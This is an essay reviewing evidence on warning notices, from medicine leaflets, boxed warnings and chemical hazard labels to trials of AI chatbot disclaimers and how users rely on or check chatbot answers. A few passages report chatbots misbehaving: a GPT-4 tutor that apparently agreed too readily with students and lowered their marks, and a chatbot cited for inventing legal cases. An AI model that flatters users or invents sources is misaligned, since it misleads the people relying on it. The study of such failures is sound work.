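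Many people still overestimate the risk of a side effect when the word describing it appears next to a number. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 45.0% thought that a "common" side effect, with "up to 1 in 10" printed beside it, was likely or very likely to happen to them (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017, *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence…*). Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding the word to a numerical range raised estimates for every side effect. In the same trial, it made no real difference whether the text read "may affect" or "will affect", so a deployer probably has little to gain from debating whether AI "can" or "may" make mistakes.

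People who expect a side effect are more likely to feel one, which doctors call the nocebo effect. In a trial that Yang and colleagues review, two groups took a placebo. Of the participants who had read the standard side-effect information, 54.5% blamed the tablet for their symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who had read positively framed information.

A number without a baseline can frighten people as much as a word can. In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors said that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase was about one extra case for every 7,000 women, or 0.014%.

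"AI can make mistakes" is vaguer than "common" or "rare", because it would be true of a chatbot that gets one in three answers wrong and of one that gets one in a million wrong. If a deployer publishes an error rate, the rate needs a denominator that users recognise, such as "about 1 in 10 answers about leave", with no adjective like "common" or "rare" next to it.

### Long inserts and their readers

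American pharmacies hand out FDA-approved leaflets called Medication Guides with certain drugs. Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 185 guides, which averaged 1,923 words and were written at around a tenth- or eleventh-grade reading level. The auditors rated only one guide as suitable for patients. When researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the patients' average comprehension score was 52.7%, and those with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower.

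In a national survey, 87% of patients who had received a guide rated it average or easier to understand. But people are poor judges of whether they have understood a document, which is one more reason to distrust ratings of a notice.

In an experiment with 1,397 adults, readers understood two one-page designs better than a four-page guide, but they were no better at applying the information to a decision. A study of three European leaflets suggests that readers have more trouble finding information than understanding it. They found 75% of the topics researchers asked about and understood roughly 90% of what they found, so they both found and understood about two-thirds of the topics.

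Estimates of how many patients read the insert vary widely. Webster and colleagues cite research in which over 70% read it when they got a new medicine. *Multicentre quality improvement initiative to improve patient education and safety* reports 12% in its own small clinic sample and 47% in a national survey of 2,897 British patients. *Utility of patient information leaflet and perceived impact of its use* gives a range of 40 to 97% across countries.

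Part of the spread probably comes from people meaning different things by "reading". Of 55 South African inhaler patients in *Outcome of illustrated information leaflet on correct usage of asthma-metered dose inhaler*, 52 had looked at the manufacturer's leaflet, six had read the text, and one claimed to have understood it. Most of the others could not read. Similarly, a company that counts how many users open its page on AI limitations learns how many looked at it, but not how many read or understood it.

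### Boxed warnings and the people they scare off

The FDA introduced boxed warnings in 1979. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* describes the format as a black border, a heading in bold capitals and a bulleted list of risks. The FDA can require a boxed warning without proof that the drug causes the harm, as long as plausible information links them.

Boxed warnings can change what doctors prescribe. In a 2026 analysis of Americans with asthma, *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, montelukast use fell after the drug received a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects, even though causal evidence for those effects is lacking. Use of comparable drugs rose slightly over the same period. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* reports that use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell 38.0% among Medicaid patients after the FDA published safety concerns.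 The researchers think this may have harmed public health, since some of those patients presumably kept smoking.

These are observational studies, so other events may explain part of each fall, and other evidence is mixed. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* notes that many prescribers don't follow them. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs for cancer patients, cites a meta-analysis of public health advisories, which often led to less use of a drug but only brief increases in monitoring of patients who took it. This is worrying because monitoring would let patients keep the benefit while doctors watched for harm. But monitoring takes effort at every appointment, which a doctor can avoid by not prescribing the drug.

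The most heated dispute is about antidepressants. In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning because trials had found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children and adolescents on the drugs than on a placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, almost double, with a margin of error from 1.28 to 2.98. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

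Critics believe the warning led to deaths. According to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people after the warning, and suicidality fell but suicides rose. The American Psychiatric Association had feared from the start that the warning would do more harm than good. The best-known evidence comes from Gibbons and colleagues, who linked a 22% fall in prescriptions of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, to a rise in youth suicides.

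Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, reject this argument and consider the warning justified. Studies like that of Gibbons and colleagues compare prescriptions and suicides across whole populations, so they can't show that the young people who died had gone without treatment. The Australian paper also repeats the charge that critics cherry-picked the data. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee behind the warning, praised the defence in a commentary (Goodman and Storch, *Duty to Warn*, 2020), but noted that the evidence for the defence was mostly correlational too.

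The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes, because the trials counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour while the critics count deaths. The evidence that the drugs raise suicidality in young people comes from placebo-controlled trials, so it is stronger than the evidence that the warning raised suicides. But an accurate warning could still do harm if it kept enough people from a treatment that would have helped them. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Pies and Dawson, 2026) concludes that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young. Pies also points out that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the box warns of "homicidal behavior".

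In October 2026 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced new measures to explain to patients the risks of suicidal thoughts and lasting sexual problems with antidepressants (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports plans for a patient card about suicidal behaviour.

A warning can be accurate and prevent every harm it describes, yet still leave patients worse off. Suppose a drug saves 30 of every 1,000 patients who take it and kills five. A warning that prevented all five deaths but scared off 200 of those patients at random would lead to about one more death overall, because the drug would have saved about six of the 200. Deployers should make the same comparison for an alarming AI notice, weighing the errors it helps people catch against the correct answers employees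 miss because they stop asking the chatbot.

Readers may be less likely to give up a product they benefit from if a warning tells them what else to do. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares two warnings to Scottish doctors about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia. The evidence of reduced prescribing is much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one, and the researchers link this to differences in how regulators designed and distributed them. They also cite earlier research in which FDA warnings had more impact when they clearly specified what prescribers should do. The Scottish warnings aimed to reduce prescribing, so the study doesn't show that a clear instruction also keeps people using a product they benefit from. But a notice that only describes a danger leaves readers to choose a response, and giving up the product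 is often the easiest one.

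## What do workplace hazard labels show about telling people what to do?

Companies that sell hazardous chemicals to American and European workplaces must label each container with statements that describe the hazard and separate statements that tell workers what to do about it.

### One label, element by element

These labels follow the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a United Nations scheme that countries write into their own laws. The GHS sorts chemicals into hazard classes, such as flammable liquids, and divides each class into categories by severity. The class and category determine most of the label's words and symbols, so manufacturers don't compose their own warnings.

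OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard Labels* (2012), a card from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, lists six elements. Take a bottle of acetone, a solvent that workshops use to remove grease. The product identifier is the name "acetone", and the supplier identification tells the worker which company to contact. The signal word is "Danger". (The GHS has only one other signal word, "Warning", for less severe hazards.) The pictograms are a flame and an exclamation mark, each in a red diamond. The remaining two elements are *hazard statements*, which describe what the substance does, and *precautionary statements*, which tell the worker what to do. Slightly shortened, acetone's main ones are:

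| Hazard statement | Matching precautionary statements |
|---|---|
| Highly flammable liquid and vapour | Keep away from heat, sparks and open flames. No smoking. |
| Causes serious eye irritation | Wear eye protection. If in eyes, rinse with water for several minutes. |
| May cause drowsiness or dizziness | Avoid breathing vapours. Use only outdoors or in a well-ventilated area. |

The left column corresponds to system-focused wording, and the right column to user-focused wording. The GHS also has precautionary statements for storage, disposal and emergencies, so a worker with acetone in her eyes can learn from the label what to do. Chatbot footers rarely tell users what to do after they have acted on a wrong answer.

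"AI can make mistakes. Check important info" also includes a hazard statement and a precautionary statement, though both are vague. A GHS-style notice for the holiday chatbot would pair a known fault with an action, for example "May quote last year's carry-over limit. Check the limit in the leave policy before you book."

Workers can find more detail in the chemical's safety data sheet, a longer document. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* page describes the sheet's fixed 16-section format.

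### The current rules

OSHA revised its labelling standard in May 2024, mainly to match the seventh revision of the GHS. The first deadline was January 2026, but OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026) moved all the deadlines back by four months because the agency had not finished its guidance. For single substances, manufacturers, importers and distributors had until 19 May 2026 to comply, and employers had until 20 November. For mixtures, the deadlines are 19 November 2027 and 19 May 2028 respectively. Bergeson (2026) reminded employers in *Revised HCS November 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching* that they must update their own workplace labels and train staff on newly identified hazards.

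Many employers may be using old safety data sheets. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026), only about one in five sheets in workplace libraries dates from after the 2024 rule. Some of the older sheets may still be accurate, and the deadlines for mixtures have not yet passed.

The European Union also revised its rules in 2024, adding requirements for label format and deadlines for relabelling when a chemical's classification changes. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) postponed these changes to January 2028, partly because of the cost to industry. In November 2026 ministers approved a further delay to 1 January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). European labels already have to include hazard and precautionary statements, so the delay does not affect whether workers get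 instructions.

### How well do workers understand the labels?

Standard symbols and wording help only workers who understand them. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) concluded that comprehension is generally low but varies widely between symbols. The table shows results from three studies in that review and from *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, a 2022 study of hospital cleaners in Tehran.

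| Workers | Best understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| 150 industrial workers, Malaysia | Flammable (99.3%) | Compressed gas (27.3%) |
| 68 hospital cleaners, Iran | Flammable, harmful to the environment (both 88.2%) | Skin irritant (25.0%) |
| 115 farm workers, South Africa | Wear gloves (74.8%) | The other nine symbols (none above 50%) |
| 31 trade and industry workers, Ghana | Skull and crossbones (81%) | Four of six symbols (none above 50%) |

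Sathar and colleagues also discuss a study of South African workers who regularly handled chemicals, but they give two sets of figures for it. Comprehension of the skull and crossbones is 81% in one set and 98% in the other, and comprehension of the flame is 61% and 93%. The percentages are therefore unreliable, although these two symbols were the best understood in both sets.

A flame looks like the hazard it stands for, but the GHS symbol for skin irritation is an exclamation mark, which also stands for eye irritation, drowsiness and several other hazards. Workers can see from it that there is a hazard, but not which one. Cleaners probably come across skin irritants more often than most of the other hazards, yet only a quarter of the Tehran group understood the sign. The American standard for safety symbols requires 85% correct answers, and only two of the 11 signs tested in Tehran met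 that standard.

The South African farm workers' pesticide labels carried symbols, but 52% of the workers did not know this. Those who did look at the symbols often interpreted them through their own social and cultural background. *South African farm workers' interpretation of risk assessment data expressed as pictograms* warns that such misreadings lead to hazardous exposures. Users could also misread an icon on an AI notice, since nobody has taught them what a small triangle beside an answer means.

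Symbols may work better alongside text. In an experiment that Sathar and colleagues describe, 90 students and 45 chemical safety professionals answered questions about safety data sheets faster when the sheets had pictograms as well as text. All of them could read the text, so the experiment shows that symbols help people find information but doesn't show that they can replace words.

Signal words aren't very informative by themselves either. American pesticide labels use "Caution", "Warning" and "Danger" for increasing levels of toxicity. In *Improving consumer understanding of pesticide toxicity labels* (2024), Hosni, Segovia and colleagues asked 166 people to rank products by toxicity and make purchasing decisions, using labels with either these words, traffic-light colours or skull symbols. They concluded that the words did not communicate toxicity adequately. Users would probably learn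 little about how bad an error could be from "Caution" at the start of an AI notice.

Some workers can't read the label. In *Pesticide Use and Safety Behaviors Among Farmers in Rwanda's Eastern Province*, local officials reported that safety instructions are often in English or another language that most farmers don't know, so farmers ask the shop's dealer instead. One official wanted labels in Kinyarwanda that also stated the consequences of ignoring the instructions. A company whose chatbot answers in ten languages should translate its notice about the chatbot's limitations into all ten.

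### Does training change what workers do?

The GHS recognises that training is essential but contains no rules on it. Training can improve comprehension a lot, though the size of the gain is hard to predict. Sathar and colleagues describe two American studies by Lesch in which people learned the meaning of hazard symbols. In the 2003 study, the training included a description of an accident connected with each symbol. Afterwards, younger participants answered 88% of questions correctly and older ones 68%. In a similar study in 2008, the figures were 43% and 41%.

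These studies measured what people understood, so they can't show whether training made anyone act more safely. The scores can also overstate knowledge, because someone who guessed every answer on a true-or-false test would average 50%. *Assessing Pesticide Safety Knowledge Among Hispanic Migrant Farmworkers in Oregon* (McCauley, Shapiro and colleagues, 2004) reports an average score of 78.4% for 414 farmworkers on a true-or-false test of pesticide safety. If the workers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 57% of the answers.

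A worker can also know what to do but be unable to do it, and training won't solve that problem. A label may tell her to wash her hands after handling a pesticide, but she can't if the farm has no tap near the field. Similarly, an employee can't check the leave policy if it's on a server she doesn't have permission to open.

People who have used a product without trouble may stop reading its instructions. *Knowledge and Practices of In-Home Pesticide Use*, a survey in Uganda, found that only 48% of respondents read the manufacturer's instructions before using insecticide at home. The most common reason for not reading them, at 44.2%, was having used the product before. These people would miss any change in the formula or concentration. Similarly, if a deployer replaces the model behind a chatbot but the screen stays the same, regular users have no reason to read the notice again.

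### Amateurs and professionals

Most people who use chatbots have no training in how chatbots fail, so they are more like home gardeners than farm workers with a safety certificate. British rules let the writers of pesticide labels assume more knowledge in professional users than in amateurs. *The Labelling Handbook*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, explains that amateur users don't need training, so their labels must be unambiguous and must not presume any knowledge of pesticides.

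Amateur products must also display "Use pesticides safely. Read the label" on the front of the pack, according to HSE's *Pesticide product label images for printing*. This is almost as general as "Check important info", but it is easier to follow because the gardener only has to turn the pack around.

In *Linguistic and Location Effects in Compliance with Pesticide Warning Labels* (2004), Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues studied how the wording and location of pesticide warnings affect compliance among amateur and professional users. Because they measured compliance, their design is a better model for testing an AI notice than the comprehension studies above. A deployer could vary the phrasing and position of its notice separately and count how many new and experienced users open the source.

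### Why safety professionals rank warnings low

Safety professionals don't rely on a label if they can avoid it. Their *hierarchy of controls* ranks protective measures from most to least reliable:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by buying parts that don't need degreasing with acetone.
2. Substitution replaces it with something less dangerous, such as a water-based cleaner.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people, for example with a ventilation system that extracts the vapour.
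4. Administrative controls change how people work. They include labels, training and procedures.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as goggles, protects one worker at a time.

The measures are ranked in this order mainly because the higher ones depend less on what each worker does. Ventilation clears the vapour even when a worker is tired, new to the job or unable to read the label, while a label protects only workers who read it and follow it every time. Suppose 40 workers each use acetone once a day for 250 days a year, for a total of 10,000 uses. If they follow the label 95% of the time, 500 uses are unprotected. With ventilation that works 99% of the time, only 100 uses are unprotected, even if every worker ignores the label.

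A label also leaves the hazard in place, so a single lapse can hurt someone. Many of its instructions call for protective equipment, the least reliable measure on the list, and these fail if equipment such as goggles is missing or doesn't fit.

*Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA* argues that American regulators forget these weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency approves pesticides on the assumption that users can and will follow every direction on the label. But a label works only if, among other conditions, users have access to it, can read, and understand its language. In one case, a federal appeals court ruled an approval unlawful partly because the directions were impossible to follow. In another, three women who had worked on the same farm while pregnant gave birth to children with congenital anomalies. The farm had not kept workers out of freshly sprayed fields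 or followed the label's requirements. The women depended on their employer to follow the label, though this does not prove that the pesticides caused the anomalies.

Labels are still useful despite the ranking, because they deal with the danger that remains after the better measures are in place. For example, a workshop may have no good substitute for acetone, and ventilation does not protect eyes from splashes.

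The company with the holiday chatbot has similar options. It could stop the chatbot from answering questions about leave balances, or have it retrieve the figure from the HR database instead of generating one. It could also make the booking system reject requests above the limit, which would protect even employees who never read the notice. Asking employees to check the answer is more like giving workers goggles, because both depend on the person following the instruction.

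### Acetone is always flammable

Chemical hazards are mostly stable, so regulators can list them. Scientists can test acetone once and assign it a standard statement because it is always flammable. But a chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and get it wrong the next because the user phrased it differently or the company changed the model. A deployer has no official table of hazard statements to copy from, and a general-purpose chatbot can fail in too many ways to list.

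The precautions differ too. Keeping acetone away from flames makes sense every time, because the liquid is always flammable. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, nine checks in ten will only confirm its answer, and users can't tell in advance which check will find the error. They may reasonably come to see checking as a waste of time. The severity of the harm is also harder to state in a notice, because it depends on what the user does with the answer. The same wrong date could spoil a quiz or make someone miss a court deadline.

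The comparison works better for a chatbot with a narrow job. A company can test its HR chatbot on the questions employees ask, find that it confuses this year's leave carry-over limit with last year's, and write a hazard statement about that error. The next update could make the statement wrong, much as a safety data sheet can go out of date. The precaution "Check the limit in the leave policy before you book" will probably last longer, because it is still good advice if the updated chatbot makes different mistakes about leave.

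## Do the notices on AI products change how people use the answers?

Only a few teams have tested chatbot notices by randomly choosing which users see them, and their results conflict.

### A trial of ChatGPT's footer

The most direct test used OpenAI's wording. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short patient cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, read an explanation, presented as ChatGPT's, of why the other one was correct, and then could keep their answer or switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

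Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% with it. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that simple warnings may not be enough to calibrate trust in AI, but their title makes a stronger claim that the numbers do not support.

The odds ratio for switching with a notice versus without one was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a notice, that interval includes effects from cutting switching to about 8% to raising it to about 32%. The trial therefore can't rule out that the notice halves the influence of a chatbot's advice, which would be a large effect.

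The interval is wide partly because students rarely switched. The 186 students made 558 decisions and changed their minds in roughly 87 of them. A trial would need about 600 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in switching from 15% to 10%, and this one had about 280.

Kıyak and colleagues offer another explanation for the result, which is that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a further caution could not lower their trust. They base this on the *weight of advice*, a measure of how far someone moves from her first answer towards the advice:

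$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If someone guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, hears the advice "500" and settles on 350, she has moved 50 of the 200 toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.25. The students' average was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. The comparison is loose, because a student with two diagnoses to choose from can only keep hers or switch, which scores 0 or 1, so the average of 0.15 is the share of decisions in which students switched. But the explanation is plausible, since a notice can't do much to reduce reliance that is already low.

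The trial also could not show whether the notice helped students catch mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly wrong, and whether students kept or changed their answers did not show whether they could spot an error. There is weak evidence that the notice made students think more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the group with the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the other group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .059).

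### How to score reliance

To test whether a notice helps, researchers need advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 American crowdworkers answer each question alone, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answer again.

The researchers analysed only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, because a person who already agrees with the advice has no decision to make. That leaves four possible outcomes:

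| | She follows the advice | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is better | Correct reliance on the model (A) | Underreliance (B) |
| The advice is no better | Overreliance (C) | Correct self-reliance (D) |

Two rates summarise the table. *Relative reliance on the model* is the share of good advice that people follow, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of bad advice that they resist:

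$$\text{relative reliance on the model} = \frac{A}{A+B} \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{D}{C+D}$$

Bo and colleagues combine them into an *appropriate reliance ratio*, which divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice:

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{A/(A+B)}{C/(C+D)}$$

Suppose 20 employees each guess how many holiday days they can carry over, and the HR chatbot disagrees with all of them. The chatbot is right for ten employees, and seven of them switch to its answer. It is wrong for the other ten, of whom four switch and six keep their own answer. Relative reliance on the model is 7/10 and relative self-reliance is 6/10. The rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that employees follow good and bad advice equally often, so their decisions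 show no ability to tell the two apart.

The ratio can make an alarming notice look better than it is. If the notice scared the employees so much that only two followed the good advice and one followed the bad, the ratio would rise to 2, but the number of good decisions would fall from 13 to 11. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the two rates.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

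Some of the crowdworkers saw the same sentence at the end of every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added, in the chatbot's voice, that it might not know the whole context. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Correct answers earned a small bonus. In the table of results, an estimate counts as reliance if the person moved it more than halfway towards the advice.

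| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: resisted bad advice | 44% | 56% |
| Logic: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
| Jars: resisted bad advice | 39% | 47% |
| Jars: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the notice followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The researchers also tried two more elaborate treatments, highlighting the words that GPT-4o was least sure of and removing the final answer so that people had to work it out. Neither significantly improved the ratio on either task, and the notice did not significantly improve it on the jars.

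The evidence for the logic result is weak. The improvement in the ratio has a p-value of .04, and the researchers made nine such comparisons on the logic questions alone, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance. The notice also made no detectable difference to how many final answers were correct. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after people saw GPT-4o's advice. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's would have brought it to 62.1%.

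The notice may have worked better on the logic questions because people could act on it there. The researchers had asked everyone not to use outside sources, so "verify" could only mean thinking again. A person can reread a logic question and test the chatbot's argument against it, but looking at a photograph again won't reveal the beans hidden in the middle of the jar. Bo and colleagues also note that the advice about the jars was longer, which may have led some people to copy the answer and others to ignore it.

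Whether a notice helps also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The researchers gave participants good and bad advice about equally often, but most deployed chatbots are probably right more than half the time. If relying on the chatbot means adopting its number completely, the notice lowered the share of good advice that people followed from 47% to 39% and raised the share of bad advice that they resisted from 68% to 79%. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, the notice increases the share of good decisions from 57.5% to 59%. If nine pieces of advice in ten were good, the same behaviour would cut that share from 49% to 43%. The fall from 47% to 39% could be due to chance, but a notice that helps users of a poor chatbot could harm users of a good one.

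The notice may also have had a useful effect on confidence. Across all the groups, people's confidence in their logic answers rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. Among people who followed the advice, the notice was the only treatment with which confidence rose less when the advice was bad than when it was good.

### A tutor that gave bad advice

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested similar reminders in a real course, where the marks counted. In spring 2024, 199 computer science students at a Canadian university answered a difficult database question on their own and could then revise their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a line such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

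The tutor was bad at this question. Students asked it things like "is option c correct?", and the researchers think it was too inclined to agree. Revising lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, but the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The reminded students also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22. The researchers suggest that the reminders prompted students to explain themselves more fully.

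When a tutor's advice is mostly bad, any notice that makes students ignore it will protect their marks, so the experiment can't show whether the reminders helped anyone tell good advice from bad. The experiment is still closer to ordinary use than the crowdworker one, because the students were working on an actual assignment and could check the advice against lecture material. No student mentioned the reminders in their comments. Several wanted easier ways to check the advice, such as citations to the textbook, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes.

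### Two older experiments

Two earlier experiments tested systems that are now obsolete, but they got positive results from notices that contained no instruction at all.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 answers each, generated with GPT-3.5. Six answers were accurate, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. For example, one subtle version changed "white" to "pale violet hue", while the obvious version of the same answer changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies. Half of the participants saw a warning modelled on ChatGPT's 2023 footer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

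People shown the warning recognised 32% of the subtle falsehoods and 57% of the obvious ones, compared with 25% and 48% for people without it. Both groups rated the accurate answers about the same (4.00 out of 5 with the warning, 3.98 without). This is what a notice should do, and it is evidence against the worry that a general warning only makes people equally suspicious of everything.

However, the task made the participants unusually alert. They had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when they are trying to get something done, and two-thirds of the answers were false. Even so, participants who saw the warning missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than participants without the warning, but were about as likely to "like" or share them.

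*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, 2021) tested a spoken disclaimer in the spring of 2020. Thirty-two adults read questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants, which replied with advice that Siri, Alexa or Google Home had given in an earlier study. Clinicians had judged all of this advice harmful in the situations described. One question was from someone taking a blood thinner who had a headache, and the suggested painkillers included aspirin. After half the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

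Participants said they would contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer, compared with 4 of the 64 without it. The difference is large, but participants were only stating what they intended to do, and they had just heard the word "doctor". *But it sounded confident*, a later study of medical chatbots, found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion. That willingness did not increase for a rash, which participants saw as low-risk.

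In 54 of the 128 cases, participants said they would follow the harmful advice. The assistant had repeated each question before answering, sometimes accurately and sometimes garbled, and 33 of the 54 cases came after an accurate repetition. Participants apparently took being heard correctly as a sign that the advice was sound. A notice on a modern chatbot has to counter the same impression, because the chatbot almost always understands the question.

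### What a review of the research concludes

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to organisations that offer chatbots to customers, patients or employees. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They think information about where a particular system tends to fail is more promising, though few studies have tested it.

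They also criticise what researchers measure. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a notice doesn't change people's decisions, researchers usually can't tell at which step it failed.

The review's conclusion about general warnings relies heavily on the trial by Kıyak and colleagues and on an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which a warning made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. The review omits two experiments with more encouraging results, the one by Nahar and colleagues and the one with the database students. Blanchard and colleagues also cite Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but that experiment did not measure awareness, and the notice was its most successful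 treatment. "Weak and mixed" is still a fair description of the evidence, but the review makes the evidence look slightly worse than it is.

Better models may not solve the problem either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual resources. A notice that only told these people to be careful would have helped them little, because they were failing to get or use correct information that the model could supply.

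### Why the results differ

None of these experiments varied only the wording, so wording may explain only part of the disagreement. Kıyak and colleagues used a footer with the instruction "Check important info", while Bo, Wan and Anderson used a longer reminder that seemed to come from the chatbot. But the first experiment involved medical students working on ambiguous cases, and the second involved crowdworkers solving puzzles. Any of these differences could explain why one notice appeared to work and the other did not.

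How much people relied on the AI before they saw a notice probably matters more. The medical students took ChatGPT's advice only about one time in six, which left little for a notice to reduce, but the crowdworkers without a notice followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. Trust surveys are a poor guide to this starting level. Before using the tutor, the database students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7, yet most changed at least part of their answer after talking to it.

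Participants also had little opportunity to check the answers. The crowdworkers had to avoid outside sources, the medical students' cases had no single correct diagnosis to find, and people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment judged the answers from what they already knew. An employee who can open the leave policy in one click can more easily follow a notice that says to check, so these experiments may underestimate the effect of notices when the source is close at hand. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

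The experiments could also overestimate the effect, because participants saw a notice between two and 18 times in a single session, while researchers were paying attention to their answers. The most positive results are for the outcomes that took participants the least effort, such as rating an answer as less accurate or saying that they would call a doctor. The notices did not change the decisions that medical students had to make.

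### What people do in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 user replies to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. The replies came from publicly shared or donated conversations. A language model classified each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "Are you sure?") or challenging it by asserting an error or offering a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of replies.

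This is compatible with Kelley and colleagues' survey, in which 75% of people said they check at least sometimes, because someone who questions one answer in four can truthfully say that. But neither figure is the share of answers that people verify. Biswas and Lin could not see whether a user opened another website, so they counted a person who looked up the answer elsewhere without telling the chatbot as accepting it. They also counted asking the chatbot whether it is sure as checking, although that only consults the source of the possible error, as the New York lawyer did when he asked about the invented cases.

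The data also exclude the last answer in each conversation, because Biswas and Lin needed a reply to classify. An employee who reads "ten days", closes the window and books her holiday would not appear. People who share their conversations may also be more engaged than most users.

The data give some evidence on notices inside answers. When an answer suggested that the user check or confirm something, the odds that the user would check it instead of accepting it were about 23% higher, and the odds of challenging it were about 24% higher. If 29 users in 100 would otherwise question an answer, about 33 would question one with such a suggestion. Disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty were also associated with more checking and challenging. These are correlations, though, and a chatbot may add such phrases mostly when the question is difficult, which could itself make users more suspicious.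 Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, length and model, but they could not adjust for everything. The findings also don't apply to static footers.

Answers often give little help to users who want to check them. In 31.9% of the answers, the chatbot referred to an outside authority such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may have disappeared when the conversations were exported, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, telling people to check important information is less useful when the answer mentions "studies" without identifying them.

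Some people check an AI's answer only when something looks wrong. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they check if the answer seems suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works for obvious errors but will miss most subtle ones. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no warning recognised only a quarter of the subtle falsehoods.

Users also question answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because users notice errors when code doesn't run.

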